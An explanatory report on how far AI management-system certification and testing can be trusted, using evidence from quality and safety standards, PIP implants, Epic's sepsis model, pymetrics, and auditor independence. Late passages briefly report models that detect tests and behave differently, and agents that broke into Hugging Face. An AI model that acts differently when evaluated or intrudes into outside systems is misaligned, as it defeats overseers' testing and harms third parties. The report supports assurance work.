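Researchers have studied ISO 9001 for decades, and their results show how misleading a simple comparison of certified and uncertified firms can be. In *The economic value of accredited management systems certification*, Li, Moffat and Kneller (2026) linked British certification records to company accounts. Firms certified to ISO 9001, or to the environmental standard ISO 14001, had on average about 48 per cent more revenue than uncertified firms, 31 per cent more employees and 17 per cent higher revenue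 per employee.

Much of this gap was due to selection bias, because the firms that chose certification already differed from those that didn't. Once the researchers allowed for firms' age and legal form, the revenue gap shrank to about 12 per cent and the productivity gap to about 8 per cent. The remaining 3 per cent gap in employment could have been due to chance. The researchers then compared changes within newly certified firms with changes in firms that never certified, and found no clear short-run effect on revenue or productivity.

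This finding is more credible because UKAS, Britain's accreditation body, published the research and had an interest in a more flattering result. Li and colleagues point out that their methods could have missed a small benefit. They also found that firms with established certificates, especially smaller firms, maintained their revenue better through Brexit and the pandemic. That comparison is weaker evidence of cause, because managers who prepare well for a crisis may also be more likely to keep a certificate up to date.

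*Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) studied nearly 1,000 companies in California, matching those that adopted ISO 9001 with similar ones that did not. The adopters were far less likely to go out of business afterwards. Matching makes the comparison fairer, but it accounts only for differences that appear in the data. Owners who privately expect to close within two years have little reason to seek certification, which could explain part of the difference in survival.

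Revenue and survival are also poor measures of the quality of a company's AI systems. A CV-screening company could grow quickly while its model rejected qualified women. Two studies of OHSAS 18001, a former standard for managing health and safety at work, are more relevant because they measured harm to people, but they reached different conclusions.

In *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024) combined certifiers' records from 1995 to 2016 with American injury data. Workplaces that sought certification already had fewer injuries and illnesses than comparable ones. The researchers used matching and difference-in-differences to estimate that certification reduced the number of cases by a further 20 per cent, and the number serious enough to restrict someone's work or move them to another job by 24 per cent.

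*Effectiveness of OHSAS 18001 in reducing accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Vester Thorsen and colleagues, 2024) compared 805 Danish workplaces that adopted a certified system with 12,297 that did not. The adopters' risk of a severe accident was already 14 per cent lower two years before certification and was 15 per cent lower three years after it, so the difference barely changed. The study found no reduction in reportable accidents overall either.

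The Danish study was large enough to make this absence of change informative. If certification had cut the risk by a further 20 per cent, the adopters' risk would have fallen from 86 to about 69 per cent of the other workplaces' risk, which is below the 95 per cent confidence interval of 75 to 97 per cent after three years. But the two studies counted different kinds of harm in different countries, so both could be right.

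The studies may also differ on when certification begins. Li and colleagues note that firms typically make changes over the 12 to 24 months before they receive a certificate. The Danish workplaces' lead two years before certification may therefore partly reflect early preparation, as Dyreborg and colleagues acknowledge. In that case, the standard may have made workplaces safer before they were certified. A study of ISO/IEC 42001 should take its first measurements more than two years before certification.

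Even the American result may not carry over to fairness in hiring. When a worker is hurt, colleagues usually notice, the employer loses that worker's labour and the law often requires a report. If a model wrongly scores a qualified woman too low for an interview, she and the employer may never find out. A management system that depends on people noticing and reporting problems therefore has less information to act on.

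### Companies that follow the standard only for the audit

The average effect of a certificate can also hide large differences between its holders. In *Why Do Standardized ISO 14001 Environmental Management Systems Lead to Heterogeneous Environmental Outcomes?*, Yin and Schmeidler (2008) reviewed earlier studies of the environmental standard. Some studies concluded that certified sites improved, and others concluded the opposite. Researchers also disagreed about whether certification added anything to having a management system.

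Yin and Schmeidler thought this was because companies with the same certificate were doing different things. They used a survey of all American certificate holders and found that sites differed widely in how far they had made the standard part of their daily work. Sites that had done so were more likely to report that their environmental performance had improved, and to credit certification with part of the improvement. So were sites that had added clear performance goals and tracked progress towards them. The sites reported these results themselves, and a manager who has worked hard on a system may be inclined to think it helped.

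Other research, which compared certified sites with uncertified ones, supports the same explanation. Only the sites that implemented ISO 14001 well had better environmental performance than uncertified sites, and certified sites as a whole were not significantly better.

Suppose the same is true of 100 certified CV-screening companies. Forty use their release procedure every week, and their models have an average impact ratio of 0.88. The other 60 update their records shortly before each audit and average 0.78, the same as uncertified companies. The average for all 100 is then 0.82. An employer that prefers certified suppliers would do slightly better on average, but six times out of ten it would pick a company whose certificate made no difference.

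The employer can look for signs that the company uses its management system daily. It could ask for the last ten fairness reports and check whether the company produced them at regular intervals or all in the week before the audit. It could also ask for an example of a release the company stopped. Yin and Schmeidler's finding about goals suggests that a company with a numerical target for its impact ratio deserves more confidence than one that only reviews outcomes.

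A company's reason for seeking certification may also matter. Li and colleagues cite a 2012 IAF survey in which 47 per cent of respondents sought it to improve how their business worked, 32 per cent because customers required it, and 13 per cent to satisfy regulators. They conclude from earlier research that companies that mainly want the certificate tend to change as little as they can. If so, requiring every AI supplier to get certified would bring in more of the companies that benefit least.

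### Information security

ISO/IEC 27001 would be a close comparison because software companies use it and it shares its structure with ISO/IEC 42001. A sound study would compare breach rates at certified companies and similar uncertified ones, but research has concentrated on other questions.

Mirtsch and colleagues surveyed 125 certified German companies about their motives and the effects they had experienced, but had no uncertified companies to compare them with. In a separate analysis, Mirtsch and colleagues (2021) found that larger and more innovative firms were more likely to hold the certificate, so selection bias is a problem here too. *An Empirical Investigation of the Economic Value of Information Security Management System Standards* (Shoraka, 2011) found that share prices did not react to announcements of certification, and reacted to a breach in the same way whether or not the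 company was certified. Investors' reactions don't show whether certified companies have fewer breaches.

In security, a simple comparison of certified and uncertified companies could make certification look harmful, because companies often invest in protection after an attack and large companies attract more attackers. Research on Israeli firms that corrected for these problems found that security controls reduced the chance of a breach. This supports using the controls, but it doesn't show that certification reduces breaches.

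### The PIP breast implants

An assessment can fail completely, as it did with Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants. In 1997 PIP hired TÜV Rheinland, a German certifier, as its notified body under the EU directive that then governed medical devices. TÜV Rheinland assessed PIP's quality system and the implant's design file, which specified an approved medical gel. But PIP filled many of its implants with a cheaper gel made from industrial silicone.

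TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. Jean-Claude Mas, PIP's founder, later admitted that he had ordered his staff to hide the truth from the certifier. They hid the industrial silicone and presented records that matched the approved design. TÜV Rheinland did not examine PIP's business records or have the implants tested.

Surgeons began reporting that PIP implants were rupturing unusually often. In March 2010, inspectors from the French regulator found the industrial silicone at PIP's site. Hundreds of thousands of women around the world had received the company's implants. A French court convicted Mas of fraud in 2013 and sentenced him to four years in prison.

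PIP was insolvent, so some of the women sued TÜV Rheinland. One of them, Elisabeth Schmitt, had received her implants in Germany in 2008 and claimed €40,000. She argued that if TÜV Rheinland had checked PIP's delivery notes and invoices, it would have found that PIP was not using the approved silicone.

The EU Court of Justice ruled on her case, *Schmitt* (C-219/15), in February 2017. It held that notified bodies had no general duty under the directive to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records. But once a notified body had evidence that a device might not comply, it had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations. The court also held that notified bodies' work is meant to protect patients, but it left the conditions for claiming damages to national law.

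Schmitt lost in Germany later that year, because the German courts found nothing that should have alerted TÜV Rheinland. Other claimants did better. In 2018 France's highest civil court overturned a judgment that had cleared the certifier, and in 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal held that the certifier had been negligent. In a 2020 case brought by a health insurer, Germany's Federal Court of Justice decided that a notified body can in principle be liable for damages if it neglects its duties.

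The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 dealt with the weaknesses that PIP had exploited. It requires unannounced visits and sample tests, which the earlier directive did not. For devices in the highest risk class, notified bodies must also check, where appropriate, that the quantity of material the maker bought or produced matches the number of finished devices. A company that claims to have filled 10,000 implants with approved gel must therefore be able to show that it had enough approved gel to fill them.

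An auditor of AI companies could use the same idea. If the CV-screening company showed 52 fairness reports for the year, the auditor could ask for the log of the servers that deliver the model to customers. If the log lists 61 versions, nine have no report. A company would find this check much harder to cheat than a review of only the records it prepared for the audit, because different people keep the two sets of records for different purposes.

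Software is also easier to test than an implant, because an employer can buy an ordinary licence and submit its own CVs without entering the company's premises or harming anyone. A dishonest company could recognise the tester's account and give it a different model from the one other customers use, so the tester should sometimes use an account that the company can't identify.

PIP is a poor guide to AI certification in two respects. First, PIP set out to deceive its assessor, whereas an unfair hiring model is more likely to result from old data or a badly chosen threshold, and an honest company's records could reveal either problem. Second, TÜV Rheinland had a role under EU device law, which *Schmitt* interprets. The CV-screening company's certifier works under a private contract, so a rejected applicant could not rely on the ruling alone to sue it.

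### Workday and the date of a certificate

When a certified AI company is accused of selling a harmful system, concluding that its certificate was worthless requires at least that the accusation is true, that the certificate was valid at the time and that its scope included the system.

Workday, an American company whose software many employers use to handle job applications, shows why the dates matter. Derek Mobley sued the company in a federal court in California in February 2023. He said he had applied for more than 100 jobs through its software without success, and that its screening tools discriminated against him because he is Black, is over 40 and has a disability. Workday denied this.

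In July 2024 the judge allowed much of the case to continue, on the theory that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers that used its tools. In May 2025 she gave preliminary permission for other applicants aged 40 or over to join the age discrimination claim. Neither ruling decided whether the software had discriminated.

Workday announced its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in 2025, two years after Mobley sued. The rejections he complained of in 2023 therefore can't show that a certified management system failed or that one would have prevented the problem. Anyone assessing later applications would first have to check whether the certificate's scope covered the screening features in dispute.

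The age claim covers applications from September 2020 onwards, so it includes periods before and after the certificate. If selection rates by age became public for both periods, a researcher could look for a change. Certification might not be the cause of any improvement, though, since a company defending a large discrimination case has other reasons to improve its software.

Even a proven failure at a certified company would, on its own, be weak evidence that certification doesn't work. If three of 100 certified companies and 60 of 1,000 uncertified ones had a serious incident, newspapers could report three failures at certified companies even though their incident rate was half that of the others.

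### An audit of Cruise in hindsight

The Cruise accident of October 2023 is better documented. In San Francisco, a human-driven car struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her and stopped. It then made a programmed manoeuvre to pull over while she was still underneath it.

Surve and colleagues applied their 159 audit questions on ISO/IEC 42001 to the public record of the accident. They could answer only 51, and on 50 of those they recorded a nonconformity. These concerned four areas:

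- Cruise's management, including how completely the company communicated about the accident and how it reviewed and corrected problems
- the taxi's perception, because it did not keep track of the pedestrian beneath it
- its control software, which chose to pull over instead of staying still
- human supervision, because remote staff could not intervene before the manoeuvre was over

The method distinguishes between problems that an ordinary audit would grade the same. Surve and colleagues graded both the poor communication and the decision to pull over as major nonconformities, but the first requires new reporting rules and the second requires changes to the control software and more tests.

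The 50 nonconformities don't measure how badly Cruise ran its business, because investigators write about what went wrong and seldom describe the routines that worked. Surve and colleagues stress that the 108 unanswered questions don't show that 108 practices were missing. They also used the same documents to score Cruise and to interpret the scores, so they don't present the exercise as independent proof that their method works.

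The accident is not evidence against certification either. Cruise could not have held an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate at the time, because ISO and IEC published the standard two months later, in December.

An auditor visiting Cruise before the accident would not have had the investigators' reports, but by asking good questions might have discovered that remote staff had no quick way to keep a taxi stationary, or that nobody was clearly responsible for giving regulators a full account. The fault in the control software would have been much harder to find from documents. To find it, someone would have had to think of a person trapped under the car and test, in a simulator or with a dummy, what the car would do next.

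## Does a test result hold in real use and after updates?

A test result describes one version of a system, on one dataset, in one setting. Critics of testing object that a buyer never uses exactly that combination. For example, the laboratory measured an impact ratio of 0.84 for version 30 of the CV-screening model. The employer would learn little from that figure if its own applicants differed from the people whose CVs the laboratory used. The figure could also go out of date if conditions changed, for instance if factory closures brought in many applicants with long careers in one firm. It stopped applying when the company retrained the model.

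A better dataset helps only with the mismatch between the test CVs and those of current applicants. It can't include CVs from next year's applicants or show how a future version of the system will behave.

### The Epic sepsis model

Hospitals are a good place to check developers' figures, because they record what happens to patients whether or not the software raises an alarm. In 2018 Epic Systems, an American maker of health-record software, released a model that warns staff when a patient is likely to develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

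*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's model on 38,455 hospital stays. The study measured the area under the curve, which is the chance that the model scores a random patient who develops sepsis above a random patient who doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. Epic's model got 0.63. Its fact sheet had given 0.76 to 0.83, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*. The model missed 67 per cent of the patients who developed sepsis. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight* reports that it identified only 7 per cent of the sepsis patients who had not received antibiotics in time, for whom a warning would have been most useful.

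Part of the gap arose because the two sides measured different things. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepts that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but objects to its use of billing codes to define sepsis. The model also used antibiotics as an input, so it could "predict" sepsis in patients whom doctors were already treating. A developer's figure can therefore be correct without measuring what the buyer needs to know. Likewise, a CV-screening model could be very good at predicting whom recruiters used to shortlist but poor at predicting who can do the job.

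Epic disputed the findings but released a second version in 2022. It also adopted the international consensus definition of sepsis, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the second version on 227,091 patient visits at four American health systems. The area under the curve ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, in line with Epic's own 0.83 to 0.86. The old version scored 0.65 to 0.84 on the same visits, so a hospital that judged the new version by the 2021 result would have been too pessimistic. More than 100 organisations were still using the old version in August 2025.

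The developer's figure held up this time, but a hospital couldn't have set up the model from that figure alone. To catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan needed an alert threshold of 14 and Emory Healthcare needed one of 37. Between 13 and 26 per cent of the patients flagged at these thresholds had sepsis, depending on the site. All four sites had first tuned the model on their own past patients, so the study doesn't show how the model performs without tuning. The researchers also excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in their first hour without a blood count, because Epic advises against using such early scores. This removed 30 per cent of the sepsis cases at Michigan.

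Other Epic tools have had similar problems. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled outside tests of five of them, including models that predict readmissions and missed appointments, and found lower and far more variable performance than Epic had reported. Differences between hospitals' patients explain some of the variation. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that Epic's first sepsis model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more people with several illnesses.

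### A vendor's average and one employer's applicants

The best evidence on hiring concerns pymetrics, a company whose models score applicants on how they play online games. For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), Bommasani, Bana and colleagues obtained records of about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Overall, the models recommended 52.5 per cent of applications from Black applicants and 58.3 per cent of those from white applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90. That agreed with what pymetrics researchers had published.

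The researchers then examined each position separately. In 10.6 per cent of the positions with enough data, the ratio for Black applicants was below 0.8 and the gap was too large to be explained by chance. Those positions received about a quarter of all the applications that Black applicants sent. Yet pymetrics had tried to remove such gaps from every model before use.

The study doesn't include pymetrics' own test results for those models, and most applicants did not state their race. It still shows that an acceptable average across a vendor's clients is weak evidence about any one client. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that auditors measure each position separately, and point out that New York City's guidance on bias audits doesn't address the difference. The employer in the example should ask for results on the job it is filling.

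Sometimes there are too few real applicants to test on. BABL AI's *Bias Audit for New York City Local Law 144* (2026) covers an automated interviewer sold by the hiring-software company Eightfold. For the results by race, language models simulated the candidates, and only the candidates' names indicated their race. The auditor warned prominently that real interviews might produce different results.

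### When the world changes

A system can also start behaving differently when nobody has changed it. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted the first Epic model's alerts before and after COVID-19 arrived. Three weeks before their first case, the hospitals together had 10,159 patients and 953 alerts a day. Three weeks after it, they had 6,634 patients and 1,363 alerts a day. The University of Michigan switched the alerts off in April 2020 after nurses complained.

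The study did not measure accuracy, and many of the extra alerts may have been correct, because hospitals had cancelled routine operations and the remaining patients were sicker. But a hospital that had planned its staffing around one alert for every eleven patients now had one for every five.

### Testing a language model and testing the product

A company that builds a product on someone else's language model may want to rely on the supplier's test results. In 2025, Singapore's AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of the government's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), ran a pilot to find out what testing the finished product involves. The pilot brought together 17 organisations that used generative AI and 16 specialist testing firms, which had to examine the application, not just the underlying model.

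AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) gives two reasons why testing a product differs from testing a model. The first is context, since a hospital can tolerate far fewer invented facts than an internal help desk using the same model. The second is complexity, since a product adds documents, filters and other software, any of which can fail. For example, the CV-screening company's language model might interpret text perfectly while the company's own software passes it only the first page of each CV.

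Testers therefore used standard benchmarks, which use the same questions for every system, for only five of the 17 applications, mainly to test for general risks such as offensive content. They relied more on simulated cases and product-specific data. Finding or creating suitable test data was a problem for 13 of the 17 applications.

Some testers also checked the product's intermediate steps. Softserve tested an application at Changi General Hospital that summarised medical reports and recommended follow-up for patients. As well as judging the final text, it checked the facts that the language model had extracted and whether the recommendation followed from those facts under the medical guideline. The foundation notes that an error in a single fact, such as the number of polyps in a colonoscopy report, can make an otherwise good summary worthless.

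The case closest to CV screening was a product from Mind Interview, a Taiwanese company, that scores candidates' answers to three interview questions. AI Verify Foundation's *Fairly AI x Mind* (2025) explains that the tester, Fairly AI, attached identical answers to invented candidates of different sexes and races and compared the impact ratios with a threshold of 0.8. Fairly AI also checked that good answers scored above average and bad ones below. The scores varied between runs and drifted over time, so the tester had trouble deciding how often to repeat each test.

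The pilot is good evidence of how practitioners test products, but not of how well the products work, because the organisers did not ask to see the results. Most testers also ran only a few hundred cases. IMDA has since turned the lessons into voluntary guidelines, the *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026).

Some recent models can also distinguish tests from real use, which makes their test behaviour a weaker guide to how they will behave in real use. Briefly's *Testing can't keep up with rapidly advancing AI systems* says that an AI safety report with contributions from more than 100 experts found that this had become more common.

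### Monitoring by group

The obvious remedy is to keep measuring. Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to monitor how those systems work, as Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues explain. For the CV-screening model, the company and the employer would have to track selection rates for each group, because the overall rate can stay the same while the rate for women falls.

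Monitoring takes time to detect a change. Suppose 150 men and 100 women apply each week, and an update reduces the women's impact ratio from 0.85 to 0.64. After one week, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 0.44 to 0.91, so the ratio might not have changed. After four weeks it would run from 0.53 to 0.76, and the company could be fairly sure the ratio had fallen. By then the model would have scored 400 women. A test on 1,000 stored CVs before release would have given the same precision without affecting any applicants.

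For a group with ten applicants a week, monitoring could take most of a year to detect a change. It is therefore a poor substitute for a test before a planned update. It is much better suited to unplanned changes, such as a pandemic or a new kind of applicant.

### Limits agreed in advance

Retesting everything after every small update would be expensive, so regulators have looked for ways to let developers make some changes without a new review. In the United States, the maker of an AI medical device normally needs a new review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since Congress amended the law in 2022, the maker can instead have planned changes reviewed in advance, along with the device, in a predetermined change control plan.

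Under FDA guidance of December 2024, the plan has three parts: a description of the changes the maker intends to make, the methods for developing, testing and releasing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. A maker of software that marks tumours might plan to retrain it on images from new scanners, provided the retrained software still finds at least 94 per cent of tumours in a fixed set of scans and at least 92 per cent in every age group. The plan authorises the maker to release an update without a new submission only if the update fits the plan and meets both limits.

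An outsider has judged the limits beforehand, and the maker can't adjust them after a disappointing result. But the maker still runs the tests itself, and a plan covers only changes that someone foresaw.

Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act requires a new conformity assessment when a high-risk AI system is substantially modified. Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change after release that the provider did not plan in its initial conformity assessment and that affects the system's compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems. A change to the purpose for which the provider assessed the system also counts. For systems that keep learning, changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation are not substantial modifications.

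This resembles the American arrangement, with one large difference: the FDA reviews the device maker's plan, whereas the CV-screening company assesses its own hiring software. It would therefore write its own plan and decide for itself whether a change was substantial. It also can't sensibly skip a test because a change is minor, since it doesn't know whether the change has affected compliance until it measures the new version. An employer that makes a substantial modification, for example by connecting the product to another language model, takes on the provider's duties under Article 25.

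The rule is hardest to apply to gradual change. AI agents, for example, plan and carry out tasks with little supervision and may adapt as they work, so there may be no single update to assess. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace can't currently meet the Act's requirements.

Voluntary certification schemes have the same problem. In ISO/IEC's 2024 working draft on such schemes, the note on patches and updates begins "Not sure how to tackle this". The drafters asked how much a certified system could change before it needed reassessment, and suggested that each scheme might have to state its own rule.

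### Retesting triggers and the yearly audit

A company can write such a rule for itself by listing the events after which it must retest. The CV-screening company could list a new model, new scoring instructions, a first client in another country, an impact ratio below 0.8 in monitoring, and six months without a test. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) advises evaluators to use pre-release tests to decide how often to reassess a system and what should prompt action. It also suggests keeping a regression set, a fixed collection of cases to run on each new version, and comparing the results with the previous version's where no absolute threshold exists.

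A yearly surveillance audit of the management system is a much weaker safeguard against a bad update. Suppose a company sells 12 AI products and made major changes to two of them this year. An auditor who picks three products at random has a 55 per cent chance of missing both. Even if the auditor picks a changed product, a missing retest would be found almost a year late if the change came a week after the last visit.

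The auditor can do better by asking for the list of changes first and choosing from it. ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires every surveillance audit to include a review of changes, but a certifier may take this to mean changes to the management system, such as a new policy or office.

### When the supplier replaces the language model

Suppose the CV-screening company's product runs on a general-purpose language model, and the supplier replaces that model with a newer one. The new model does better on public benchmarks, and the company hasn't changed its own software. The company reruns the product on 1,000 stored CVs, 600 from men and 400 from women.

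| | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, cut-off of 60 | 240 (40%) | 136 (34%) | 0.85 |
| New model, cut-off of 60 | 330 (55%) | 180 (45%) | 0.82 |
| New model, cut-off of 70 | 264 (44%) | 112 (28%) | 0.64 |

At the old cut-off, the product still passes a threshold of 0.8. But the new model gives higher scores, so 510 people would get interviews instead of 376. An employer with time for only 376 interviews would raise the cut-off to 70, and the ratio would fall to 0.64. Like the hospitals with their sepsis alerts, the company has to set the cut-off again before it can interpret the other results.

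It doesn't have to redo everything.

| Subject | What to redo | What can stand |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Impact ratios, true positive rates and precision for each group and combination of groups, at the cut-offs employers will use | The recruiters' judgements of which test applicants are qualified |
| Data | The check that the test CVs are not in the model's training data, and the supplier's account of its data sources | The number of people from each group in the test CVs, if the mix of applicants is the same |
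| Accuracy and robustness | Accuracy, the variation between repeated runs, and all tests with altered layouts, bad scans or text added to raise a score | Tests of the software that extracts text from PDFs, if nobody has changed it |

If the company had trained the old model further on its own CVs, it would have to repeat that training on the new model before running any of these tests. Its counts of who is in those CVs would still be correct.

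Several management records should have prompted the retest. The supplier's contract should require notice when the model is replaced, and a register of components should show which products use it. The release procedure should treat a new language model as a new version even when the company's own code is the same. ISO/IEC 42001 requires the company to repeat its risk and impact assessments when significant changes are proposed, so both assessments should have an entry dated before the switch. If the supplier's notice went to the purchasing department and nobody told the testers, an auditor could trace the failure through these records and raise a nonconformity.

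Under the AI Act, the company would have to decide whether the replacement was a substantial modification. If its original assessment had allowed for a new language model provided the impact ratio stayed at 0.8 or above, a result of 0.64 would put the change outside what the assessment allowed. If the assessment had never considered a replacement, the company would have to show that the product still met the Act's requirements, which would be difficult with that result.

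A supplier might also change the model without telling anyone. The company can check for this by scoring the same 50 CVs every morning and comparing the decisions with the previous day's. If random variation normally changes two decisions, and one morning 11 have changed, the company should stop sending out scores until it has found out why.

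## Who does the checking, and what they are allowed to see

The CV-screening company can score the same 50 CVs every morning because it has the model, the CVs and the logs. An outside assessor sees only what the company provides, and the company usually pays the assessor's fee. The value of a certificate or test report therefore depends partly on the assessor's independence, skill and access.

| | Auditing the management system | Testing the model |
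|---|---|---|
| Skills | Interviewing, sampling records, recognising a weak risk assessment | Statistics, building test sets, attacking models, some knowledge of recruitment |
| Access | Policies, logs, minutes and staff | The version on sale, suitable CVs with group and outcome labels, sometimes the model's internals |
| How a dishonest company could mislead the assessor | Write the records in the week before the visit | Supply a different version from the one customers use |

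Few people are good at both auditing management systems and testing AI systems. An auditor with only the AI experience that ISO/IEC 42006 requires may never have run a fairness test, and a good statistician may not know how to find out in an interview whether staff follow the release procedure.

### When the client chooses and pays the assessor

Suppose an auditor finds that the CV-screening company's impact assessment barely mentions applicants. If she grades this as a major nonconformity, the company has to wait for its certificate and may choose another certifier next time. Grading it as minor keeps the company happy, and outsiders are unlikely to notice. This incentive to be lenient can affect her judgement even if nobody offers a bribe. Testing laboratories have the same incentive, as do the auditors of hiring tools in New York, whom the employer or vendor may choose and pay.

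The best evidence on how much this matters comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required certain factories to hire private auditors, who measured emissions and sent reports to the regulator. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with 473 factories. About half of them continued to choose and pay their own auditors. For the rest, the researchers changed the system in several ways:

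- They assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund.
- They sent independent engineers to repeat a random sample of the measurements, which they called back-checks.
- In the second year, they also paid auditors according to their accuracy.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust). The engineers took their own measurements and found that 59 per cent did. Auditors under the new system were 80 per cent less likely to report that a factory met a limit when it didn't. The factories they audited also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with the worst polluters cutting the most.

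Auditors who worked under both systems also reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from having more honest auditors. But the researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and back-checks together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

Back-checks would work well for AI testing. A second laboratory can run the same version of the CV-screening model on the same CVs, and if the model's scores don't vary at random, the selection rates should be exactly the same. If the second laboratory repeated the tests behind one report in five, chosen at random, it would have an 89 per cent chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of catching a laboratory that had falsified ten reports. Management-system audits are harder to back-check because a second auditor would interview other people and sample other releases, and could reach a different conclusion even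 if both auditors had been careful.

Gujarat also had fixed pollution limits and a regulator that could punish factories. ISO/IEC 42001 sets no limit on the impact ratio, so independence would only make an auditor more willing to report that the CV-screening company had broken its own rule.

### What accreditation does about this

ISO/IEC 17021-1, the standard for certifiers of management systems, treats a certifier's income from its clients as a potential threat to impartiality. Certifiers must identify such threats and show how they deal with them. They may not advise a client on its management system, and a person who has advised the CV-screening company must wait two years before auditing it. Accreditation bodies check that certifiers follow these rules and send assessors to watch some audits.

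This prevents an auditor from judging procedures she helped write. But the CV-screening company still chooses its certifier, negotiates the fee and can take its business elsewhere. Watching an audit is also a weaker check than the engineers' visits in Gujarat, because the auditor knows someone from the accreditation body is in the room. The accreditation body also charges the certifiers it assesses. European law puts notified bodies under closer supervision, but the manufacturer still chooses and pays them.

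*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes stronger rules for assessors of the most capable, or "frontier", AI systems. The lead author works at AVERI, an institute that promotes such audits. Assessors would have to disclose their financial relationships and observe a cooling-off period when moving between industry and audit work, in either direction. Standard terms of engagement would stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. The paper also calls for ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit, and for an "auditor of auditors" with the power to revoke accreditation. This body would be modelled on the PCAOB, which oversees the auditors of American public companies.

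Some assessors already decline payment. Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that it accepts no money from OpenAI for the work, although OpenAI pays for computing and provides devices and workspace. But a company can also influence an assessor by controlling access. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, says that AI companies have given it access and "tokens", meaning free use of their models. An evaluator that publishes a harsh report could lose both and have much less to study. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers work with four companies, acknowledges that METR's reliance on good relations with them shaped the process.

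### What each level of access can establish

Stephen Casper and colleagues (2024) made the early case for deeper access in *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. With black-box access, an assessor can only send inputs to a system and read its outputs. White-box access adds the model's internals, such as its weights (the numbers it learned in training) and the calculations it makes on each input. "Outside-the-box" access covers information about how the developer built and uses the system, including its data, code, documentation and internal test results. Interviews with staff help an assessor understand that material.

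| Access | Fairness | Data | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Selection rates and impact ratios on the tester's own CVs | Very little, although weak results for a group may point to a gap | The effects of new layouts, bad scans and trial-and-error attacks |
| Model internals | Signs that the model is using information about an applicant's sex | Hints that particular CVs were in the training data | Stronger attacks, and most formal proofs |
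| Data, records and staff | How people decided who was "qualified", and which cut-offs clients use | Counts of each group, sources, and records lost in cleaning | Past incidents, failed tests, and which version customers received |

A laboratory can answer the employer's original question with queries alone. Given a suitable set of CVs, it can measure how often the model selects women and men without knowing anything about the model's internals. Its main problem is confirming that it has the same version as other customers, and the company's release log would help with that.

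Access to a model's internals makes the greatest difference to adversarial tests. Suppose the model calculates its score from 300 numerical features of a CV. A tester who can only query the model would need 301 queries to estimate how a small change in each feature affects the score, one for the original CV and one for each change. A tester with access to the internals can get all 300 effects at once by calculating the gradient, and can then concentrate on the features that affect the score most. This tester still has to turn the result into a CV that a person could plausibly submit.

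An assessor who can inspect a model's internals still needs the training dataset, or reliable records of it, to find out how many people in it were aged 55 or over, because the model's weights don't contain a list of applicants. Staff can tell the assessor things that nobody wrote down, for example that the company stopped testing scanned CVs when the engineer who ran the test left.

Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that even full access to a finished model comes too late for some risks. Outside evaluators have often received only the final version, shortly before its public release, but the developer's own staff may have used earlier versions for months. Apollo Research cites the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The problem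 arose much earlier in development, so testing the final version could not have caught it. Many risks also depend on procedures, such as whether the company's monitoring covers every use of a model and how staff respond to a warning.

Deeper access risks exposing a company's trade secrets and showing applicants' data to more people. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material only to part of the audit team, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement, or using AI to summarise information that is too sensitive to share. They want access to be proportional to the audit's scope and the level of assurance. By that rule, the CV-screening company wouldn't have to show its internal messages to a laboratory that only needs selection rates.

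### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

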